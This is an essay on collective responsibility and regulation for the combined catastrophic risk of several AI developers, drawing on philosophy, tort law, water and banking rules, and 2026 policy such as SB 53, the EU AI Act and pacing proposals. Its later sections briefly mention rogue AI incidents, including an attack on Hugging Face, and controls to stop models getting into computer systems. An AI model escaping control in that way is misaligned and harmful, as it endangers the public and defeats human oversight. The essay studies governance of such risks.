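The philosopher Virginia Held asked in a 1970 paper whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible. In her best-known case, strangers on a subway train watch one passenger attack another, although together they could easily stop him. Held thought they could be responsible as a group for failing to act when any reasonable person could see what to do.

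In another of her cases, a building collapses on a man and three passers-by can't agree on how to free him. The right action isn't obvious, so we may not be able to blame them for failing to take it, but they may be responsible for not organizing themselves to decide. The five developers are more like these passers-by. They can see that the total risk is too high, but not how much each of them should cut. They also have far less excuse for staying unorganized, since they have years rather than minutes, as well as lawyers and an industry body. Competition law may restrict what rivals can agree, but the developers can ask a government to set a limit.

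Schmid proposes that strangers can be blamed in this way only if they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. The developers partly meet this condition. They can easily divide 2% into five shares of 0.4%, but nobody can yet measure risk well enough to tell whether a developer has kept to its share.

Held later wrote that the responsibility of a random gathering is distributed among its members. Radenovic (2024) calls this careless, since the responsibility of people who calmly watch someone drown isn't divided among them. Parfit likewise denied that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide, and said his two gunmen don't each deserve half the blame of a single murderer. If he is right, having four rivals doesn't reduce a developer's blame to a fifth.

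#### Group agents

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organized group can be an agent with judgments of its own, and can be responsible for what it does. Suppose a company's three directors agree that a model should be released only if its tests are sound, its safeguards work and its weights are secure. One director doubts only the tests, another only the safeguards and the third only the security, so each opposes the release. But if the board votes on each question separately, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the company releases a model that no director wanted to release.

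Braham and van Hees (2009) say in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that Pettit calls this kind of case a "problem of no hands". They think he concludes too quickly that no individual is responsible. In this example, the directors could have seen where their procedure was leading and asked for a final vote.

List and Pettit's theory supports holding a company responsible, but not the industry, which has no common procedure for making decisions. Pettit has suggested that treating a loose group as responsible can sometimes encourage it to become organized enough to deserve the treatment. That could be a reason to address demands to "the AI industry", but doing so is risky because each company can agree that the industry should do better without changing anything itself.

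#### Responsibility voids

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees define a responsibility void as a situation in which individuals' interactions produce an outcome for which no one is responsible. Under one common test of causation, every developer counts as a cause of collective overshoot, even though it looks like a void because no single developer took the total from 0% to 4.9%. The test counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough for the outcome. Any three of the five developers are enough to exceed the limit, and each of the three is necessary because two developers at 1% stay just within it. Every developer belongs to six of the ten possible groups of three.

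Each developer helped cause the excess risk and could have taken less. There is a responsibility void, where no one is responsible, only if every developer had a good enough reason for not doing so.

Braham and van Hees also show that, for a large class of situations, a decision procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only if it lets responsibility fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Their result concerns joint decision procedures, which the developers don't have, but fragmentation is a danger for any scheme that divides up the risk. One developer might be responsible for its cyberattack risk and another for its biological risk, while nobody is responsible for the total.

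Responsibility can also fall short when everyone bears some of it. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) discusses the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a possible example, in which individuals were responsible for the disaster but their responsibility seemed insufficient to address all the harm.

### Many hands, organized irresponsibility and shared duties

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for a decision when many officials contribute to it. He thought individuals could still be responsible, and he wanted to judge each official by what that person did and knew, instead of blaming only the person at the top or the government as a whole.

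In AI, responsibility is hard to assign both within a company, where hundreds of people contribute to a release, and across the industry, where several companies contribute to the total risk. Requiring named executives to approve a risk report helps with the first problem but less with the second, because no executive signs off on the total risk.

The sociologist Ulrich Beck used the phrase "organized irresponsibility" for a broader pattern in which modern institutions produce serious hazards, while their rules for assigning responsibility let everyone avoid being held responsible. If smoke from a thousand factories kills a forest, and a court requires proof that one particular factory killed it, every factory can avoid liability. Beck also criticized setting pollution limits one substance at a time, although people take in the substances together.

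On Beck's view, more detailed safety frameworks could make accountability worse. The more exactly each policy defines what one company must do, the easier it is for that company to prove that the excess risk isn't its fault. But vague policies would be no better, since nobody could tell when a company had broken one. Beck's diagnosis supports making someone responsible for the total risk as well as for each company's contribution.

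In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young describes a single mother who faces homelessness because she can't find an affordable apartment near her work, although the landlords and agents she deals with have broken no rules. Young calls this a structural injustice. She is less interested in blame than in changing the processes that produce it, and she argues that everyone who takes part in them shares a responsibility to do so, mostly by acting with others. How much someone should do depends on factors such as their power, how much they benefit and whether they can act through an existing group.

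Young's approach fits collective overshoot well because it doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. The developers would have the heaviest duties, since they profit from the risk and have the most power over it. Investors, the companies that supply computing power, large customers and governments would have some too. The approach also gives developers specific things to do, such as supporting a common limit and sharing the information needed to enforce it.

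Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's book, objects that responsibility can't stay forward-looking forever. If people ignore such a duty for years, we should be able to blame them for that. This seems right. A developer that joined the industry before anyone understood the total risk may have been blameless at first, but it becomes less so each year that it knows about the problem and does nothing to solve it.

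### The defense that restraint would make the world less safe

Many developers would accept that the total risk is too high but still refuse to pause because, as Anthropic argues, careless rivals would then take the lead. If a pause would in fact raise the total risk, a developer is justified in continuing, because that is the better choice. If a pause would not raise the risk, but the developer had good reason to believe it would, the developer may be excused for continuing.

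In a 1988 draft, Parfit uses an example to show why people's beliefs matter when we judge what they should do. Ten miners are trapped together, equally likely to be in either of two shafts, and the water is rising. Closing the right gate saves all ten, closing the wrong one saves nobody, and closing a third is certain to save nine. The rescuers should close the third gate, even though they know one of the others would save all ten. But Parfit judges people by what they ought to believe on their evidence, so a company can't excuse itself with a belief it holds because it is convenient.

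The defense depends first on what rivals would do. If one of the five developers closed, each of the other four would have to raise its risk to about 1.25% to bring the total back to 4.9%. That could happen, but the company needs evidence that it would.

A company deciding whether to pause also has to consider the chance that others would follow its example. Suppose a pause would reduce the total risk to 2% if rivals joined in and raise it to 6% if they raced ahead. Pausing would then lower the expected total risk if the chance of rivals joining in were above about 27%. A company that says "nobody would follow" should be able to explain why the chance is lower than that.

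Even when the defense succeeds, it covers only the risk a developer must take to keep its position. A developer that could cut its risk from 1% to 0.7% without falling behind can't justify the extra 0.3 percentage points by pointing to its rivals.

The company must also be trying to change the situation it complains about. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that someone who does the best they can alone may still have failed in a duty if they could have persuaded their group to do better. A developer that relies on this defense should therefore support an enforceable limit on everyone, say publicly what it would do if rivals accepted one, and let outsiders check its claims about its rivals. If it lobbies against such a limit, it helps preserve the conditions it uses as an excuse.

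A developer that meets all these conditions is probably not to blame for continuing, even if the total risk is too high. Few outsiders can know whether any real developer meets them.

### What tort law does with untraceable contributors

Tort law, which decides when one party must compensate another for harm, has dealt with groups of contributors before. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If five developers are equally likely to have supplied the model behind an attack, the chance that any particular one did is only 20%, so a victim who sued all five would lose against each of them under this test.

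British courts faced this difficulty with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002) concerned three workers who had inhaled asbestos dust in several jobs. One had spent five or six weeks with one employer and about eight years with another. Scientists couldn't show whose dust had caused the disease, so the lower court had rejected all three claims. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed them. Lord Bingham conceded that an employer might have to pay for harm it hadn't caused, but thought this was "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim".

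The UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) recounts that the House of Lords, in the 2006 *Barker* case, limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Victims therefore bore the loss when other employers had gone bankrupt. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within the year and made each responsible employer liable for the whole damage. In *Sienkiewicz*, an office worker's exposure to asbestos at a factory had raised her risk from 24 to about 28 cases per million, an increase of 18%. Asbestos in the general environment was the more likely cause, but the court still held the employer liable.

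California took a different approach with DES, a drug doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, which could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a Supreme Court of California case, Judith Sindell couldn't identify which of about 200 companies had made the drug her mother took. In an earlier case, the court had held two careless hunters liable when nobody could tell whose shot had hit the victim. But both hunters were in court, whereas Sindell might not have sued the company that made her mother's drug.

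The court instead made each producer liable in proportion to its market share, according to the case summary *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)*. Judge Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, objected that the companies would have to pay without proof that they had even probably caused the injury.

To compare these rules, suppose an AI-assisted attack does $100 million of damage, and any of five developers, all negligent and equally risky, could have supplied the model. Two have gone bankrupt, and the other three have 80% of the market.

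| Rule | What the victims recover |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test of causation | Nothing |
| Share of the risk, as in *Barker* | $60 million |
| Share of the market, as in *Sindell* | $80 million |
| Full liability for each, as in Britain's 2006 law | $100 million |

Dividing liability by market share worked for the drug DES partly because the companies all made it from an identical formula. AI models differ, and a popular model with strong safeguards may pose less risk than an obscure one with none. Dividing liability by risk would be fairer, but courts would need risk estimates that nobody can yet make well.

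The most important assumption is that all five developers were negligent. In *Fairchild*, every employer had breached a duty to protect the worker. The developers have kept to their policies, so a victim would first have to persuade a court that running a 1% risk was unreasonable. *T. J. Hooper* suggests that a court could agree even if every company ran the same risk.

Sindell also argued that the drug companies had acted together, because they relied on each other's tests and marketing. The court held that this didn't amount to a common plan to test inadequately or to omit warnings. AI companies that copy each other's safety frameworks would probably have a similar defense, at least in California.

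### The limits of liability for catastrophe

All these rules apply only after someone has suffered harm. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann treated the creation of risk as the damage, but only for people who had developed the disease. If one of the five developers causes a traceable accident, it alone may have to pay, although the other four created the same risk and were luckier. Parfit thought that luck can't affect what someone deserves, so on his view the law would treat equally guilty companies differently.

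Compensation can also take too long. Mesothelioma typically begins at least 30 years after exposure to asbestos, and by then many employers no longer exist. An AI company could fail much sooner, perhaps because of the catastrophe itself.

A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% annual risk of doing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $200 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss from liability is at most $10 billion a year. A precaution that cost $50 billion a year and removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but liability alone wouldn't give the developer enough reason to pay for it. Compulsory insurance could help with smaller disasters, though no insurer could cover one of this size.

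Liability can't directly deter human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. It is most useful for harms that are serious but survivable, such as a cyberattack on a hospital network. Fear of paying for those harms may lead companies to take precautions that also make catastrophes less likely.

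## Rules that limit the total, in other industries and for AI

Liability law applies to the five developers only after something has gone wrong, whereas a limit on the total risk can make a developer's share of it unlawful before anyone is hurt. American water law and international banking rules both relied at first on separate standards for each plant or bank, as AI policy does now, but meeting those standards didn't keep the total safe.

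### Rivers that stay dirty when everyone obeys

Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory or sewage plant needs a permit to discharge pollutants into a river. The limits in the permit usually start from what a plant of that type can achieve with available technology. This standard is sensible for one plant, but it doesn't depend on how many plants share the river.

Suppose a river can absorb 100 kg of phosphorus a day before algae choke it. Five plants have permits to discharge 25 kg a day each, and rain washes another 30 kg a day off nearby farms, which don't need permits. The river receives 155 kg a day even though every plant obeys its permit.

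Section 303(d) of the Act deals with this case. A state must list the waters that remain too dirty under ordinary permits and calculate a total maximum daily load for each, meaning the most of a pollutant that the water can receive and still meet its quality standard. The state then divides the load:

total maximum daily load = point-source shares + diffuse-source shares + margin of safety

Point sources are identifiable outlets such as pipes. Diffuse sources include farm runoff and pollution that reaches the water naturally. The margin covers, in the Act's words, "any lack of knowledge concerning the relationship between effluent limitations and water quality". In the example, the state might set aside 30 kg for the farms and 10 kg as the margin, leaving 60 kg for the plants, or 12 kg each.

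The daily load doesn't bind any plant until the regulator writes each plant's share into its permit. After that, a plant that discharges 25 kg breaks the law, even though the same discharge was legal the year before.

The farms are harder to control. The Act requires no permit for most farm runoff, so their share is mainly a target, which states try to reach with subsidies and persuasion. State officials told GAO in 2013 that point sources had done much better than diffuse ones at meeting their targets under older daily loads. Although Section 303(d) contained the right kind of limit, it also went largely unused for about two decades, until environmental groups sued to have it enforced.

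### Banks that looked sound one at a time

Before 2008, bank regulators mostly checked whether each bank had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Many of the banks that failed or needed rescue in the financial crisis had met the international minimum. The rules fell short partly because a step that protects one bank can hurt others.

Suppose five banks each own $100 billion of the same bonds and have $6 billion of capital. Each decides to sell $20 billion of bonds to reduce its risk. If only one sells, the price falls by 1.5%, and every bank loses about $1.5 billion, which it can survive. If all five sell, the price falls by 7.5%. Each bank then loses about $7.5 billion, which is more than its capital, so all five fail.

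Rules that look at one bank at a time are called microprudential, and rules that look at the whole financial system are called macroprudential. After the crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, added several macroprudential rules. One of them, the countercyclical capital buffer, makes banks build up extra capital while lending across the economy is growing unusually fast. Its starting point is total private credit as a percentage of GDP. If that figure is no more than 2 percentage points above its long-run trend, the suggested buffer is zero. If it is 10 or more points above the trend, the buffer is 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. Between those points, it rises in a straight line:

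buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

With a gap of 6 points, the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets then needs another $2.5 billion of capital, even if its own lending hasn't changed. If it falls short, it must restrict dividends and bonuses. The authority can release the buffer when banks need to absorb losses. The Bank of England cut the buffer rate from 1% to zero in March 2020 as the pandemic began.

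Both the river rule and the banking rule needed a total that somebody could measure, an authority with power over it, and shares that determined what each plant or bank had to do. The banking authority measures credit as an imperfect proxy for the probability of a crisis, and the Basel Committee tells authorities to use judgment as well as the formula. That is encouraging for AI, where nobody can measure the total risk directly either.

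Under the water formula, an equal share of 0.4% for each of the five developers is also too high, because it uses up the whole 2% and leaves nothing for uncertainty or for developers the regulator can't reach. If the regulator set aside 0.5% for each of those two purposes, the five would have 1% between them, or 0.2% each. They would then have to cut their risk by four-fifths instead of three-fifths.

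### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

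SB 53 makes a developer's own safety framework legally binding. If the five developers' frameworks each allowed a risk of 0.4% and each developer ran a risk of 1%, all five would be exposed to a penalty. The same conduct would be lawful if their frameworks allowed 1%. The Act does not define an acceptable level of risk, and a company may loosen its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

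SB 53 limits comparisons with rivals more strictly than some company policies do. When a company decides what counts as a catastrophic risk, it can disregard information from its model that the public could easily find elsewhere, as long as the other source isn't an AI model. So if two companies' models both explain how to make a pathogen, neither company can disregard the risk on the grounds that the other's model gives the same information.

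The Act makes no one responsible for the developers' total risk. California's Office of Emergency Services comes closest. It receives incident reports and summaries of the risks that large developers find in their internal use of models. From 2027, it must publish a yearly report that combines incident information from all of them. The report will be useful feedback, but the office has no limit on total risk to compare it with and no power to make the developers reduce that risk.

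California also has older laws that don't depend on a company's framework. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and so created a public nuisance. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, he also alleges that OpenAI misled consumers about its testing, and he wants a court to order safer testing and development.

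A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a river. Courts have applied nuisance law to harms with many small contributors. In *Woodyear v. Schaefer* (1881), a Maryland court held that a mill owner could stop a butcher from letting blood flow into a stream, even though many others were polluting it. A court that applied the same reasoning to AI might find a developer liable even if its policy permitted the risk and its rivals were taking the same risk. But the California case is about one company's alleged carelessness. A judge would also struggle to divide a 2% limit among companies when most of them were not in court.

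### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model, assess and reduce the systemic risks it may cause, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety chapter defines levels of risk, explains which ones it would accept, allows a margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if it judges its model's risks acceptable. This margin is similar to the margin of safety in water law, except that each company chooses the margin for its own model, whereas factories don't decide how much phosphorus a river can absorb.

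The Commission has stronger powers than any Californian office. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. If it has serious concerns about a model, it can ask the provider to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. It also receives reports from several companies and could try to add up the risks they describe.

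That makes the Commission the closest thing to an authority over total risk, at least within Europe. However, its powers apply to particular models, and neither the Act nor the Code defines an acceptable total. Suppose all five developers reported a risk of 1% and gave good reasons for accepting it. To reduce the total, the Commission would probably have to object to one model on its own merits, even though the problem is the combined risk of all five.

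### The proposals to slow the frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that treats the pace of the whole industry as the problem. It warns that AI could soon automate much of AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the world has no way to slow everyone at once. The employees therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

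The copy with 1,171 signatories lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down without saying when anyone should use it. That made the statement easier to sign, but the statement doesn't specify how much risk is too much or what any company should do in the meantime. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing mechanisms for slowing down before the government gets involved.

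Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development faster than safety research could keep up, and that the Hugging Face attack showed that existing safeguards were inadequate. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that he wanted companies to take enough time to test and safeguard their best models before releasing them or using them to train successors. He did not propose a moratorium. His plan begins with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies and then among countries.

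Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. But endorsing it in principle required little of them. Martin points out in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. Both were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the essay appeared. A company whose investors punish delay has good reason to support a common rule and to wait for one before acting.

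### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

If the developers jointly promised to keep total risk within 2%, exceeding that limit would break a rule. But the promise itself might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as agreements between competitors to produce less so that prices rise. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

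By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit had already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development and potentially harming paying subscribers, as AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports.

Amodei had asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to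 Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. In 2014, the US antitrust authorities said that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this guidance doesn't settle whether they can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A developer that tells the others about a flaw in a common safety technique is probably within the guidance. An agreement among all five not to release a more capable model before June would be well outside it. Dividing a risk budget among themselves would be closer to the second case.

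A federal law on joint research offers some legal protection by limiting the damages that registered ventures may have to pay, but Holland & Knight considers the protection only partial. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. The central question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether to treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

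Antitrust law is a much weaker objection to a limit that a government imposes. Competitors are generally allowed to lobby together for a law, and when a regulator assigns each developer a share, the developers haven't agreed with one another to restrict anything. So the antitrust dispute affects who should set the limit more than whether there should be one.

A government limit could still protect existing companies from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under an antitrust waiver. His objection also applies to official risk budgets. If a regulator divides the whole 2% among the five existing developers, a sixth gets no share, however careful it is.

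Water regulators also have to make room for newcomers. A new plant generally can't discharge into a river that is already too dirty unless the river's daily pollution limit has room for it, so some states hold part of that limit in reserve. An AI regulator could reserve part of the total allowed risk in the same way, or it could auction shares of that total that expire after a year. An auction gives newcomers a chance but favors the companies with the most money. A reserve is fairer to newcomers, but existing developers would have to reduce their own risk further to create it. Either would be better than giving permanent shares to the first developers.

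### Assessors inside the companies

A regulator can't divide a risk budget without reliable information from inside each company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends giving independent assessors the access an employee would have. They would assess the alignment of a company's models and how the company monitors and restricts its own AI agents. GovAI wants these assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to raise urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that such assessments may achieve little if the findings don't influence the companies' decisions.

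Altman promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than he had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview during its four months there and may withhold information for reasons such as security. According to a researcher in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the four can read the company's internal messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

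Mowshowitz (2026) seems right to conclude, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that the assessors are credible and that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

Even full access to one company would mostly improve knowledge of that company, so someone would still have to combine the results from all five developers. METR is in a good position to start, since it has reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report and now has some access to OpenAI. An assessor that works in several companies could notice that they all depend on the same safety technique, which they might not discover on their own. This would help only if the assessor's contracts let it use what it learns at one company when it advises a regulator about the others.

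### The White House accord

The closest thing to a joint commitment so far is the accord that Donald Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

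Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, the companies will announce how they plan to introduce controls, including some to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have a board committee review its compliance by then.

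These milestones could prevent errors and violations within a company, and the failures of 2026 suggest there are many to prevent. They don't address collective overshoot, because all six companies could meet every deadline, pass every audit and still create too much risk together. Making the accord binding would turn a missed audit into a legal breach, but excessive total risk still wouldn't be a breach unless the new law also limited the total.

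The United States may have the beginnings of an authority. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of a group that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. The group could compare the companies and assess their combined risk. To limit that risk, it would need legal power over the companies and a way to check whether they complied.

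### Developers outside the scheme

An American limit would not bind developers in other countries, which are like the farms beside the river. Suppose there are three foreign developers as well as the original five, and each of the eight runs a risk of 1%. The total risk is 7.7%. If an American law cuts the risk from each of the first five to 0.4%, the total falls to 4.9%, still far above 2%. Even closing all five wouldn't be enough, because the other three create a total risk of about 3%.

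This objection is strongest against the claim that one country can bring the total down to a safe level. A national limit could still reduce the total, unless foreign developers respond by taking more risk or companies move abroad. Governments can also have some influence over foreign developers by setting conditions for selling AI services in their markets and restricting exports of advanced chips.

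In September the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before travelling to China in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed the dialogue's aims in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The two sides would share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, prevent misunderstandings and set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

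After the presidents met, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A joint limit on total risk therefore looks unlikely soon. Common testing practices would still help, because two countries can't divide a risk budget until they measure risk the same way.

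### Limits on compute, capability, pace or incidents

The most serious objection to any risk budget is that nobody can measure the risk. A margin of safety helps only if the uncertainty is moderate. If a developer's true risk could be three times its estimate, a regulator that wants to keep each developer's true risk within 0.4% must cap the estimate at about 0.13%. If the true risk could be a hundred times the estimate, the cap falls to 0.004%, which no existing test could confirm.

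A regulator could instead limit something that it can measure, as banking authorities do with credit. Each candidate leaves a way for total risk to rise while everyone keeps to the limit:

| What the rule limits | What a regulator can check | How total risk could still rise |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | Chips, electricity use and training records | Better methods produce more capable models from the same computing power |
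| Capability | Results of standard tests | Tests miss abilities, or more developers reach the permitted level |
| Pace of progress | Time between models and gains in test scores | Safety research falls behind even the slower pace |
| Serious incidents | Reports from companies, assessors and victims | Companies hide incidents, or a catastrophe comes without warning |

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of these to check because large data centers are hard to hide. SB 53 and the EU Act already set compute thresholds, but only to decide which companies have duties. A company that passes 10^26 operations must publish a framework and can then train a model with ten times as much compute.

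A cap would go further, though it would need regular revision. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, a fixed cap permits the equivalent of eight times as much compute after three years. A cap also treats careful and careless developers alike and may restrict safety research that needs a lot of compute.

A limit on capability tracks the danger more closely, since a model that can't help with a cyberattack is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic takes this approach in its recommendations for the whole industry, which tie the safeguards every developer should have to the capabilities of its models. But such a rule usually applies to each model separately, so the total risk can pass 2% just because more developers reach the threshold with the same safeguards. A regulator could correct this by requiring stricter safeguards as more developers pass the threshold,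 much as a state reduces each plant's share when a river gets more plants.

The 2026 proposals would limit the pace of AI development. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this idea, because the danger in the model comes from technology getting ahead of safety research. It also implies that the right measure is the gap between the two, not speed alone. If the industry took twice as long over each model but learned nothing in the extra time, it would postpone the risk without reducing it. The banking rule similarly compares credit with its long-run trend. But there is no agreed index of progress in safety, so a regulator wouldn't know whether a given pace was slow enough.

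Incidents are the only item in the table that records something going wrong. Bonta said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents, and a count across all companies would show whether control was getting better or worse. But Reuters reports that companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A rule that punished a high count would give companies more reason to delay disclosure or hide incidents. It would be safer to punish concealment and use the count to decide when every company's safeguards must become stricter.

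A limit on a proxy gives every developer a clear rule. If a company trains a model with twice its permitted compute, an inspector can prove the violation without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But if the cap is too high, all five developers can comply and still create too much risk, which is collective overshoot under an official rule. The cap therefore needs an authority with the duty to revise it when evidence about the risk changes, so that someone can be held responsible if it stays too high for years.

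### An insurer with a stake in the total

An insurer might also watch the total risk if it had to pay for accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a law that would require the major AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents and would encourage them to form a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so the proposal deserves some caution. Its appeal for our problem is that an insurer covering all five developers would pay if any of them caused a catastrophic accident. The insurer would therefore have a financial reason to care about the total risk, the number of developers and any flaw they share.

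Because the developers would own the mutual, each would lose money when another had an accident. A careful developer would have a reason to want a careless one inspected, charged more or refused cover. US law creates a similar arrangement among nuclear operators, who must all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers.

Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a mandate, and acknowledges that insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. The insurer can offset this by inspecting its customers and charging the riskier ones more. It would have to estimate the same risks that a regulator can't yet measure, but it would have a financial reason not to underestimate them. Like liability, insurance would do little to prevent catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, so a public authority would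 still have to address those.

### The cost of waiting

Any limit that works will delay some benefits, and people can die because of the delay. Suppose that cutting total risk from 4.9% to 2% for one year also postpones medical advances by a year, and that 100,000 people die as a result. The cut saves 29,000 lives on average if the catastrophe would kill a million people, and 2.9 million if it would kill 100 million. The limit therefore saves more lives than the delay loses only if the catastrophe would kill more than about 3.4 million people.

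So the acceptable total can't be the same for every kind of harm, and whoever sets it has to consider what people would lose by waiting. Much of that loss may be avoidable. A regulator can restrict the training of more powerful models while letting hospitals and laboratories make full use of existing ones. The five developers' products also overlap, so the public may lose little if a second company releases a similar model some months later, even though the delay is expensive for that company.
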